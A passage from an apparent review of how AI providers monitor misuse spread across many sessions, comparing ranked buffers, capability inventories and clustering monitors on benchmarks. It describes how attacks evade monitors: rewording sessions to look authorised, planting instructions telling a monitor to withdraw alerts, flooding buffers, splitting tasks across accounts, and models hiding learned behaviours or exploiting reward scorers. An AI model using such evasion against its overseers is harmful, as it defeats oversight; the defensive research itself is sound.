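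The simulated users had 10 to 400 past requests, and the buffer held at most 30. With Llama Guard as the judge, the AUC rose only slightly, from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79 for users. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at identifying what several had in common. Both models are from 2024, and a current model would probably gain more from the buffer.

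Heavy dilution still raised false positives for every classifier that Brown and colleagues tried. At a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful cases, between 81% and 87% of the buffer's flags were wrong. (Brown and colleagues call these figures false-positive rates, but they equal one minus the precision.) Judging requests one at a time was worse, with more than 99% of flags wrong when one request in 400 was harmful.

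The buffer's precision hardly changed as harmful requests became rarer, but this may not show that it resists dilution. If these tests used the same simulated users, with at most 400 requests each, then at a rate of one harmful request in 1,000, most of the users labelled harmful would have sent no harmful requests for the buffer to find. Its precision of 14% at that rate may mostly reflect the share of simulated users with that label.

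### A benchmark with attacks spread over many sessions

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares a ranked memory with two alternatives on a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. The benchmark contains 26 types of attack on seven kinds of agent, such as a customer-support assistant and an agent that manages servers. Each agent has a short written policy that defines what counts as a violation.

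In one attack, the user asks a server agent which data sources it can reach, has it summarise a configuration file in a later session, and then has it send the summary to an outside address. In another, the user asks many legitimate questions about a company, and the answers together reveal its internal structure. The second is closer to the five-component example, because no single request breaks the policy.

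The benchmark has two splits of 54 scenarios each. A scenario is a series of sessions, and every split has the same three kinds:

- 26 attacks, one of each type, with about four fragments on average among 22 to 40 messages
- 14 series of ordinary work
- 14 harmless look-alikes, which resemble an attack but stay within the agent's policy

Some look-alikes are long runs of routine approvals that end with one more request for approval. In others, two agents each receive half of an instruction, which makes their honest work look like secret coordination.

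The original split contains the attacks as Azarafrooz generated them. For the rewritten split, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded every attack session that a monitor had flagged when viewing it in isolation, with up to six attempts for each. It had to keep concrete details such as file paths, web addresses and tool names to preserve the link between sessions. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions, and the other 23 stayed as they were. The monitor then flagged no individual session in 12 of the 26 attacks. (The text gives 14 in some places, but the results for each attack show 12.) The harmless scenarios did not change.

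Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the scenarios in three ways. The per-session reader judged each session alone and flagged the scenario if any session looked harmful. The full-log reader received all messages in chronological order in a single prompt. The ranked-memory reader received at most 50 messages, ordered by how unusual they were for that agent.

To measure this, a language model first writes example sentences that comply with the agent's policy. The system turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to these points and gives a new message *x* the score

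*s*(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the centre of the compliant examples and *Σ* describes how far they spread in each direction. The message's weight is the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold *τ*, set so that 90% of the compliant examples fall below it. The memory discards any message that doesn't exceed the threshold. If it has more than 50 entries, it merges two of them, adds their weights together and shows the reader only the text of the heavier one. It picks the pair with the smallest squared distance between embeddings divided by the sum of the weights, so entries merge sooner if they are similar or have high weights.

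### What the three readers caught

| Reader | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, rewritten | False flags, ordinary work | False flags, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Ranked memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The per-session reader's perfect recall on the original split is less impressive than it looks, because the reader had about 25 chances to flag each attack, one per session. It flagged so readily that it also raised false alarms on 64% of the look-alikes. Its decline on the rewritten split was the intended result of the rewriting.

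The full-log reader's decline is more surprising. Its recall fell by almost half, although it received every message and even the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's million-token context window. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, meaning that with enough harmless material around the evidence, the model classifies the log as routine work with a few oddities.

Six of the full-log reader's 13 misses on the rewritten split fit this explanation well. In those attacks, the per-session reader still rated at least one session as harmful, but the full-log reader missed the attack even though its input included the same session.

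In the other seven misses, neither reader detected anything. The rewriting had presented each session as authorised work, such as an approved security test, and the model seems to have treated them as such whether it read one session or all of them. Dilution can't fully explain the drop from 23 to 13, because both splits contain the same amount of harmless traffic. The new wording weakened the evidence, and dilution then made what was left easier to miss.

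The full-log reader caught 5 of the 12 attacks in which no single session looked harmful after rewriting. The concrete details that the rewriter had to keep were spread over several sessions, and a reader of the whole log could connect them.

The ranked memory did best on the rewritten split, catching 19 attacks. On the original split, it also caught the questions about a company's structure, which the full-log reader had missed. Pramod and colleagues cite other research that supports the idea that a smaller selection can be better. Arike and colleagues (2026) found that monitors often do better when they see less. Hills and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes. A monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion exposed the task, but showing monitors more history didn't.

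However, CSTM-Bench did not test whether a ranked memory keeps the right evidence when space runs out. The longest attack had 40 messages and the memory had room for 50, so the memory never had to merge anything. Any advantage came from discarding compliant-looking messages, from sorting the rest, or from the instructions to the model, which differed from those used with the full log. Azarafrooz lists the effect of the instructions as an open question.

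The sample is small too. The 95% confidence interval for recall on the rewritten split runs from about 54% to 86% for the ranked memory and from about 32% to 68% for the full log. Comparing the two readers attack by attack is more informative. They disagreed on eight attacks, and the reader with the ranked memory caught seven of them. If the two readers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

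The readers and the rewriter were all Claude models. Another company's model might catch the rewritten sessions or miss different ones. Azarafrooz also used first-draft prompts and artificial data, and presents the results as evidence about designs, not as precise detection rates.

An attacker can also plant instructions for a monitor that rereads old messages. Some attacks in CSTM-Bench end with a session that claims the earlier ones were an authorised drill and asks the monitor to withdraw its alert. Others spread harmless-looking pieces of text over several sessions, and these form an instruction to the monitor when they appear next to each other in the log. A monitor that reads the full log is more exposed to the second kind of attack because it sees all the messages together.

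### Prefix stability as a measure of cost

When a language model reads a prompt, it calculates internal values for every token, or piece of a word. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse those values up to the first difference. It must recalculate the values for everything after that point, even text that has moved but not changed.

A ranked memory therefore takes less computation to reread if the top of its list stays the same. Azarafrooz measures this with prefix stability, the share of entries that come before the first change since the last check. Suppose the memory has 50 entries and a new message enters in 41st place. The first 40 entries are reusable, so the stability is 0.8. If the message enters in third place, only two are reusable and the stability is 0.04, although 49 of the 50 messages may be unchanged.

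At a stability of 0.95, the system recalculates 5% of the memory at each check, compared with 50% at a stability of 0.5. The ranked memory had an average stability of 0.44 on the original split. An operator can track stability in daily use without knowing which users are harmful or running the judge.

The measure doesn't reflect the length of the text. It also makes comparisons with the full log misleading, because the reader of the full log has no ranked memory and Azarafrooz gave it a placeholder value of 1. The benchmark's overall score is 70% detection and 30% stability, so this placeholder puts the full log ahead on the original split, 0.868 to 0.775, even though the ranked memory caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

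A rolling window is the worst case because, once it is full, each new request removes the first entry and moves all the others, so none of the window can be reused. For this reason, Brown and colleagues cite as an advantage of their buffer that its contents change much less often.

### Fragments that look ordinary when they arrive

Both ranked designs score each request by itself. Brown and colleagues say this assumes that harmful requests will on average look more harmful than most harmless ones. If a harmful fragment doesn't look suspicious enough, the monitor may drop it before its complement arrives, and it can't go back and raise the fragment's score.

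How long a fragment stays in the buffer depends on this assumption. A fragment leaves when *m* other requests have higher scores, where *m* is the buffer's size. If a share *p* of harmless requests score higher than the fragment, it leaves after about *m*/*p* harmless requests. The table uses *m* = 30.

| Harmless requests that outscore the fragment | Harmless requests before it drops out |
|---|---|
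| 1% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 300 |
| 24% | 125 |
| 50% | 60 |

A rolling window of the same size keeps only the last 30 requests, so the buffer is a hundred times better in the first row and only twice as good in the last. The third row corresponds to the trained classifier's AUC of 0.76, meaning a random harmless request outscores a random fragment 24% of the time. Those harmless requests were about hazardous subjects, so everyday traffic would outscore the fragments less often.

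The last row describes a fragment that looks no more suspicious than the average request. Nobody has tested a ranked buffer on AI research, but components A to E would probably look about as suspicious as that fragment, since each is assumed to be routine. In the example, hundreds of unrelated sessions separate one component from the next, so the buffer would drop A long before B arrived. A larger buffer would keep A for longer, but the judge would then have to read more harmless material and would face more of the problems of reading the full log.

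The threshold in Azarafrooz's ranked memory can exclude a fragment even when the memory has room for it. In one rewritten attack, the user moved between identities from session to session. The full-log reader caught the attack, but the ranked memory missed it. Azarafrooz's explanation is that the softer wording lowered the scores of the messages in which the identity changed. If so, those messages must have fallen below the threshold, because the memory was never full.

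Suspicious material can push fragments out of the buffer too. When Isak and Dressman added 25 copies of one attack session's messages to the history, the recall of a 20-entry buffer fell from 59% to 43%. Removing exact duplicates would prevent the simplest version of this, but not one that uses many different requests, each slightly more suspicious-looking than the real fragments.

A monitor can reduce the competition by keeping a separate buffer for each group of similar requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) does this across many accounts. With separate buffers, unrelated traffic no longer displaces a fragment, but the monitor still ranks the requests in each group by how suspicious they look individually.

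## Keeping an inventory of what has been obtained

A monitor that ranks fragments by suspicion tends to drop the ones that look ordinary. A capability inventory avoids this by recording every listed component that has been obtained, however innocent it looked at the time. The record is small, but it never shrinks, and it omits any component that nobody thought to list.

### How Magnet works

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, builds an inventory in four steps:

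1. Experts break each harmful objective down into the components it requires.
2. A language model reads the assistant's outputs from one session and marks each listed component as present (1) or absent (0).
3. Magnet joins the marks from all of the entity's sessions by logical OR, so a component counts as obtained if at least one session contained it.
4. Magnet flags the entity when its inventory contains a set fraction of the components of any one objective.

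The following table applies this to the fictional training method with components A to E.

| Session | Marks for A B C D E | Inventory afterwards | Share of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, A | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 20% |
| Hundreds of unrelated sessions | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 20% |
| February, B | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 | 40% |
| March, C and A again | 1 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 | 60% |
| April, D | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 | 80% |
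| May, E | 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 100% |

The unrelated sessions and the second copy of A add nothing to the inventory. If the laboratory sets the fraction at 80%, Magnet flags the user in April, when the user still lacks E. At 100%, it flags the user in May, after the user has the whole method. The provider could instead mark each draft answer before releasing it, but this would delay every reply.

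A reviewer sees a statement such as "four of the five components of this method have been obtained", which is easier to check than a suspicion score. Recording whether each component has been obtained takes one bit per component, but a provider would also want to store a link to the session behind each entry so that the reviewer can read the evidence.

The OR combines only whole components across sessions. If a user obtains half of A in one session and the other half in another, the marking model never receives all of A at once, so the inventory has the same weakness as a stateless monitor, on a smaller scale. Experts can list smaller components to prevent this, but those also appear more often in honest work.

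### Why it marks outputs

Magnet's marking model doesn't read the user's requests, because a monitor that relies on stated purposes fails as soon as a user gives one convincing false purpose. In Magnet's phishing test, the user asked for help with a site migration, a password-reset email and the removal of demo content. Those requests sound like routine office work, but the page and email the user received were parts of a phishing kit.

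Outputs also show what the user received. A refused request adds nothing to the inventory, which is correct for a record of what someone has obtained, but it means that a user who has asked for E a dozen times and been refused each time looks the same as one who has never asked.

The larger drawback is that an attacker and an honest specialist with the same outputs get the same marks. Isak and Dressman therefore treat intent as a separate signal that an organisation can combine with the inventory as it likes. A laboratory might allow a higher fraction for staff on an approved project.

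### The test on 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a stateless monitor and with a ranked buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages. All three used the same language model as the judge. The harmless scenarios came from real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Ranked buffer | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
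| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

(Magnet's precision here is calculated from its recall and F1.) The three detectors were almost equally precise, so the differences in F1 come from recall. The percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, in which case Magnet caught 126 attacks, the buffer 121 and the per-session monitor 75. Keeping any memory across sessions helps a lot, but Magnet's lead over the buffer is only five attacks, which could easily be chance.

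The duplication test, which crowds the buffer with copies of one attack session's messages, was meant to separate the two.

| Copies | Recall, ranked buffer | Recall, Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The buffer does much worse from 20 copies onwards, and 20 is also its capacity. With fewer copies, the results are erratic, and at 15 the buffer beats Magnet. Copies cannot change the result of an OR, so Magnet's variation, between 62% and 73%, probably comes from inconsistent marking. That variation is larger than the three-point difference in the main test.

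The test covered only two kinds of harm, and both were on the detector's list. Isak and Dressman also assumed that each attacker uses one user ID and does not adapt to the monitor. Nobody has tested Magnet on AI research, where the components would be harder for experts to agree on and for the marking model to recognise.

### What honest users accumulate

An inventory that never forgets will eventually flag honest people. Suppose each of the five components appears by chance in 1% of an honest researcher's sessions, independently of the others. After *n* sessions, the probability that all five are in the inventory is

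(1 − 0.99ⁿ)⁵

For 300 sessions this is about 78%. The next table also shows what happens if the laboratory flags people earlier.

| Sessions | All five components | At least four | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 11% |
| 100 | 10% | 40% | 74% |
| 300 | 78% | 98% | 99.9% |

An agent that runs ten sessions a day will run 300 in a month. By then, the laboratory would have flagged nearly every researcher working at that rate if it used the 80% threshold that gave a useful warning in April.

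The calculation is the same if the researcher never obtains any components but the marking model wrongly marks each one as obtained in 1% of sessions. Each mistake stays in the inventory permanently, so a marking model that seems very accurate on individual sessions can still fill the inventory with errors.

Real components are not independent, because most users would never obtain any of the five, while people working on related methods would obtain several of them quickly. The false flags would therefore fall mainly on the honest specialists whom the laboratory most needs to keep working. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to their attack scenarios and found that F1 hardly changed, but this is weak evidence about specialists if the added sessions were everyday conversations, which seldom contain part of a phishing kit.

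Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested an extreme version of such an inventory on 91 programming tasks. They gave a monitor error-free labels for the component each request would provide and kept one inventory for all users. The monitor stopped every attack but also refused about 22% of honest requests for the same components. Because the labels were error-free, these refusals came entirely from pooling unrelated people's requests.

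### Expiry dates

The simplest remedy is to let marks expire. If each mark lasts 30 sessions, the chance that the honest researcher ever holds all five at once during 300 sessions falls from 78% to about 4%. But the inventory would then miss the slow campaigns it was supposed to catch. The user who spreads the method over five months, with hundreds of unrelated sessions in between, never has more than two current marks.

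Some intrusion detectors reduce this trade-off. *Marlin* (2024) describes one that deletes a suspicion mark after a set time but restarts the clock when another event fits the same attack. A slow attack stays visible as long as the gaps between its steps are shorter than the expiry time. But the honest researcher in the example obtains one of the five components about every 20 sessions, so a 30-session clock would usually restart for that person too.

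Different kinds of evidence can also expire at different speeds. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (2018) considers the digital fingerprint of a malicious program, which in principle never stops being valid. Some systems can't store millions of fingerprints, however, so the paper lets its score fall from 80 to zero over 60 days:

score = 80 × (1 − (*t*/60)^(1/0.3))

where *t* is the age in days. The score falls slowly at first and reaches half its value after about 48 days. Research components resemble the fingerprint, because a technique that someone obtained in January still works in May. A laboratory that expires them does so to spare honest users and must accept that the user still has the component.

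Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, combined gradual expiry with a running risk score in a simulation of a large company's computer network. Each suspicious event updates a person's or device's risk *r* according to the rule

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

where *w* is the weight of the event. This is a gradual version of logical OR, in which two events of weight 0.5 produce a risk of 0.75. The risk then halves every six hours. Between two components obtained a month apart, a risk with that half-life would fall almost to zero, so a monitor of research would need a much longer one. Old suspicion about honest users would then last longer too.

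### Rarity and fit

Canale also gave less weight to events that happen often. With the stronger of two discounts, an event of strength *s* that occurs *f* times a day has the weight *s*/(1 + *f*/10), so one that occurs 90 times a day has the weight *s*/10. Switching from the weaker discount to this one cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day, while the share of attacks detected at the system's own alarm threshold stayed at 62%. An inventory could weight its components in the same way. This would help if at least one component is rare, but a method made entirely of common components, as A to E may be, would become harder to detect.

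A monitor could also check whether the components fit together, since an honest researcher may have obtained A for an image model and E for a language model in otherwise unrelated projects. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an AI agent. The paper lists eight capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network, and ten forbidden combinations of them. Of 1,520 public skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination on their own. These form 211,575 pairs, and pooling the capabilities of the two skills in each pair produced a forbidden combination in 22.25% of pairs.

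Most of these combinations were harmless. A human reviewer examined 200 examples, and after weighting for how common each combination was, only 18.2% of the matches were real risks. Two language models had already judged the same examples. They agreed on 159, and the reviewer upheld all 159 of those verdicts. This suggests that models could do most of this checking, although the reviewer had seen the models' verdicts, which may have influenced the result.

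In another experiment, Sun and colleagues asked a fairly small language model whether a set of requests would complete a forbidden task. The model's AUC was 0.758. To catch every set that completed a forbidden task, it would also have had to flag 48.3% of the sets that didn't. A stronger model would probably do better.

Checking for fit requires the provider to keep the outputs as well as the marks. It can also clear a dangerous user too early, because someone with a version of A that doesn't yet work with E may be able to adapt it without help.

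### Reading what an agent has saved

A research agent that learns across sessions accumulates components that an overseer can inspect. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) names memories, skills, tools and workflows as ways for agents to reuse experience without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). All of these can be stored as files, so a monitor can compare two versions of a file and mark only what is new.

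Some systems make the comparison easy. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its memory in plain text files and adds entries but never edits or deletes them, so a monitor needs to read only the entries added since its last visit. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes text files in which every change creates a permanent version, and the company's audit log records which agent and session each memory came from. A laboratory could then trace A to January and B to February even if different instances had written them. The history can still have gaps, because Anthropic lets developers redact content from it.

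A single snapshot of what an agent has stored is much less useful than a continuous record. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) points out that users who can open an AI companion's memory see its current contents but not what the system discarded. Similarly, a research agent might save A, use it to produce B and then delete A as clutter. A monitor must therefore mark every version and keep its own inventory outside the agent's control. Outside auditors also face the problem that commercial assistants may keep some memories where users can't see them (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026).

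Notes can be inaccurate even when they are complete. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined two personal agents that had made proposals their users never accepted. When the agents stored such a proposal, they recorded it as confirmed 86–100% of the time. If research agents do the same, a note that A works may describe an idea that nobody has tested. Notes can also omit facts. In *MemAudit* (2026), agents completed nearly all their tasks, but the facts about the user could be reconstructed only moderately well from the memory they left behind. If A is missing from an agent's notes, that is therefore weak evidence that the agent has never obtained it.

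Saved code is more reliable in one respect, because an overseer can run it to check whether it does what component A requires. But it may no longer include the conditions under which it was safe. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that agents can lose the limits on an observation when they turn it into a reusable skill.

### Reading updated weights

Weights are much harder to inspect. The system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) keeps training a language model while it works on a single research problem, so its experience ends up in the weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) surveys related designs, including models with a periodic "sleep" phase that moves experience from the context into the weights. A laboratory can compute exactly which numbers changed, but it can't read what the changes mean. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and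 Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an audit of memory files will not find harmful content stored in weights.

Researchers are developing ways to describe these changes in words. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to possible next words, even in text unrelated to what the model has learned, and can separate two topics that the model has learned. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a small add-on that makes a model describe how its training has changed it.

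Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) extended this approach. They trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one add-on to make every copy report its own behaviour. They tested it on 56 other models that had learned to hide a behaviour. An investigating agent with the add-on identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

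Another of their tests, which is closer to an inventory, used a model with 52 related behaviours that all served the hidden aim of exploiting the system that had scored its answers in training. The add-on revealed 16 of the behaviours but never the aim. An inventory needs only the pieces, but at that rate it would find one or two of the five components A to E.

In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) improved the training of such add-ons by averaging the weights of existing example models to create new examples. On the same 56 models, the share of answers that named the hidden behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points, or 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to 20%. Each add-on works with only one base model, and Boëlle and colleagues expect difficulty with models trained by reinforcement learning, the method used in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*.

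A more direct test for components already on the list is to ask the model to produce a listed component before and after each update and see whether its success rate has risen. A model that hides its abilities could defeat this test, and the test itself would produce restricted material.

The laboratory could also require its agents to store what they learn in readable files instead of in their weights. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, replaced weight updates with written memory in two discovery systems. Memory gave better scores on all five mathematical tasks and used 83–85% less computation on the three where they measured it. Some of the improvements were tiny, and the scores for weight updates came from earlier papers. Still, readable memory did not make these systems worse at research. The memory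 would need version records to serve as an inventory, because the system deletes old entries to save space.

### Routes that nobody listed

The main objection to inventories is that a list catches only what somebody foresaw. Pramod and colleagues make the more general point that nobody can give a monitor the full set of harmful intents, because it can't be known in advance. Isak and Dressman accept this limitation and compare Magnet to antivirus software that recognises known threats by their signatures.

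Canale's results suggest how serious the problem can be. A complete detection system found 61% of simulated attacks in one set of tests, but only 17% of attacks of types held out during tuning. The attacks were computer intrusions, and the system relied on more than lists, so the figures are only a rough guide for AI research.

One reply is that an inventory lists components rather than routes. The OR ignores the order of the steps, their timing and the user's wording, so a new route to the method still triggers the flag if it passes through A to E. Experts can also list substitutes. If A′ does the same job as A, the requirement becomes "A or A′, and B, C, D and E". A threshold below 100% covers some substitutes that nobody listed. At 60%, a route that replaces two of the five components still triggers the flag, but honest researchers also reach the threshold sooner.

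Experts could also define components by what they do, as Wang and colleagues did with their eight broad capabilities. A category such as "changes how the model is rewarded" would include techniques that don't exist yet. Such categories would also cause more false flags, and the 18.2% figure shows how serious this problem can be.

Isak and Dressman suggest that future systems might propose new lists of components automatically, but they have not built such a system. For now, a laboratory can add to its lists when it finds a gap. In Canale's simulation, one kind of data theft went undetected until Canale added a check for unusual volumes, which then caught 29 of 39 cases. A laboratory that has stored old outputs can also search them for a newly listed component and correct every inventory, whereas one that kept only the marks can only record that component from then on. With a forbidden discovery,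 though, adding the components after the first miss may be too late, because the user or agent already has the result.

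## Comparing many accounts and instances at once

A capability inventory belongs to one entity, so a user who collects components A to E through five accounts leaves five inventories with one entry each. A single inventory for all users would combine these entries, but it would also cause many honest requests to be refused, as Sun and colleagues found. A monitor can instead read the requests from every account and pool only those that resemble each other. Brown and colleagues built such a monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026) and tested it on cyberattacks.

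### An attack divided among accounts

For the test, Brown and colleagues designed an attack that no single account would reveal. A coordinating model receives a hard cybersecurity exercise and hands small parts of it to helper agents. Each helper starts with an empty context and a description that makes its part sound like ordinary engineering. The coordinator saves their answers in a database and combines them. The monitor sees only the helpers' sessions, which is all a provider would see if the coordinator ran on the attacker's own computer.

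Attackers have already split harmful work across sessions. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an outside program divided the work against thirty targets into innocent-looking tasks for Claude. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

The coordinator doesn't have to be good at the task. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the ten test exercises alone, but it solved 37% of them by handing disguised tasks to GPT-5.2. It solved 40% without the disguise, so hiding the purpose from the helpers lowered its success rate only slightly. GLM-5, a stronger model, solved 90% both alone and when it gave helpers disguised tasks. Splitting the work therefore helps an attacker most when their own model can't finish the task.

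A standard, stateless monitor caught nearly every attack that split a task over the turns of one conversation, but it caught the distributed attack only about 20% of the time.

### How the monitor groups requests

The new monitor keeps the standard monitor as its first stage and adds a memory that all accounts share:

1. The standard monitor reads a request together with the conversation so far and scores it from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
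2. An embedding model turns the same text into an embedding, which represents its meaning.
3. The system assigns the request to a cluster, which is a group of earlier requests with similar embeddings.
4. It stores the text and its score in that cluster's buffer and drops exact duplicates.
5. If the request or its cluster looks suspicious enough, a second language model reads the evidence from several sessions and decides whether to refuse the request.

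Each cluster *j* has a centre *c*ⱼ, which summarises the embeddings of its members. The routing rule multiplies the new embedding *e* by every centre, number by number, and adds up the products. The cluster with the largest sum is the closest:

*j*\* = the *j* that maximises *e* · *c*ⱼ

If this largest value is below a threshold *τ*, the request starts a new cluster and becomes its centre. Otherwise, the request joins cluster *j*\*, and the system updates that cluster's centre to reflect it. The system also merges two clusters when the same requests keep matching both.

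A request goes to the second model if its own score is high, though not high enough for immediate refusal, or if its cluster has built up enough evidence. A cluster has enough evidence when the *k* highest scores in the buffer add up to more than a set total and each is above a minimum. Suppose *k* is 3, the total is 1.5 and the minimum is 0.4. Three requests from three accounts with scores of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 would trigger a review, although a standard monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would let all of them through.

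This rule can add up weak suspicion, but only from components that reach a minimum score. If the standard monitor gave each of the components A to E a score of 0.05, none would reach that minimum, so no number of them would trigger the second model. The ranked buffers had the same difficulty with fragments that look ordinary.

The second model receives a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious entries, each with a session identifier. Its instructions are to first work out whether the evidence comes from one session or several, to give more weight to patterns that several sessions share, to treat the first-stage scores as hints, and never to follow instructions inside the evidence.

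The cluster groups requests by subject and does not identify who sent them, so honest specialists will share clusters with attackers. An honest specialist can therefore be refused because their request arrived just after there was enough evidence to justify a refusal.

### The cost of each comparison

Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling one request as

*T* = O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *q* *C*

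The notation O(…) describes how fast the amount of computation grows, ignoring constant factors. The first term is the computation for the standard monitor, which does not depend on the amount of stored traffic. In the second, *d* is the length of an embedding and *M* is the number of clusters, so *dM* is the work of comparing the request with every cluster's centre and *M* log *M* is the work of sorting the results. *C* is the computation needed to call the second model, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to that model and 0 if it doesn't.

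The obvious alternatives are to compare each request with every stored transcript, or to regroup all the transcripts whenever a new one arrives. The following table is for embeddings of 1,000 numbers each.

| Method | Multiplications for each request |
|---|---|
| Compare with 1,000 cluster centres | 1 million |
| Compare with 1 million stored transcripts | 1 billion |
| Group 1 million transcripts again | 1 million billion |

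Sorting 1,000 results adds only about 10,000 steps. A modern chip can do a billion multiplications in a small fraction of a second, so the middle row is possible. But a provider would have to repeat that work for every request, and the number of transcripts rises with every conversation, while the number of clusters rises only when people bring up new subjects.

Calling the second model is the slow step, but few requests reach it. For about 99% of requests, the waiting time stayed close to the standard monitor's.

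### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks among harmless records of coding agents and web conversations. They used either 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic as harmful. At the higher ratio, for example, 272 harmful conversations would be mixed with 27,200 harmless ones. They ran the test five times, each with fresh harmless traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and the false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations that contained a refusal.

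| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful, more false alarms | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Standard, same recall | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The standard monitor does much better here than the 20% in the earlier comparison. If that figure refers to single conversations, the difference may simply be because a campaign gives the monitor several chances. A monitor with a 20% chance of catching each of five conversations would catch 67% of campaigns.

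At 1.47% false positives, the difference between the monitors is 10.8 percentage points, or about five of the 50 campaigns. The repetitions varied only the harmless traffic, so they provide little evidence of how well the result would hold for other attacks. The last two rows are more impressive because, for the same recall, the stateful monitor interrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations. Even so, a 1.47% false positive rate means wrongly interrupting about 400 of 27,200 conversations, and a real platform has far more traffic.

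Catching a campaign is more useful when it happens early. Brown and colleagues counted the attacker's harmful steps before the first refusal, and used the campaign's full length if it was missed. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, their figure for the slowest detections, TTD₉₉, was about 32% lower for the stateful monitor (25.4 steps) than for the standard one (37.2). TTD₉₉ presumably means that 99% of campaigns had a value no higher. If so, it depends heavily on a few of the longest attacks. The stateful monitor also missed 15% of campaigns at this setting, so the figure may partly reflect whether it caught the long attacks at all.

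For the five-component method, the monitor's position in the system matters as much as its speed. The monitor runs before the reply is sent, so it can withhold component E even if it detects the campaign only at the last request.

### Why more traffic weakens the advantage

A standard monitor judges each conversation alone, so its recall and false-positive rate should stay the same however much harmless traffic surrounds the attack. With a shared memory, both can change as harmless traffic grows, because harmless requests enter the same clusters as the attack's fragments.

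Harmless requests with higher scores can displace the fragments, as in a ranked buffer for one user. If 2% of the harmless requests in a cluster outrank the fragments and the second model reads only the top ten entries, about 500 harmless requests are enough to hide every fragment. More traffic also raises the ten highest scores in a harmless cluster, because each extra request is another chance of a high score. The operator must then raise the total that triggers a review or accept more false alarms.

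Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as the traffic grows. Their published figures don't show the narrowing very clearly because they come from different false-positive rates, but they do show more false positives for similar recall. At 10 times the harmless traffic, the monitor caught up to 87.2% of campaigns with a false-positive rate of no more than 3.09%, while at 100 times it needed a rate of 4.30% to catch 85.0%. Brown and colleagues conclude that the method works best if the provider can first filter out much of the harmless traffic.

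### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They could see the suspicion scores and the cluster assigned to each request, and they could clear the monitor's memory and start again. Real attackers would rarely have such good information.

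The test exposed two weaknesses. A change of wording could make related requests look different to the embedding model, so one campaign was split across several neighbouring clusters and reviewed late. The memory also kept ambiguous requests for too long, which caused false alarms.

Brown and colleagues fixed the first weakness by letting a request draw on related clusters instead of only the nearest one. To fix the second weakness, they removed duplicates, ranked the remaining entries by how suspicious they were and showed the second model only the top of the list. The first fix helps if the new wording moves a request to a neighbouring cluster, but not to an entirely different one. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works very hard at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

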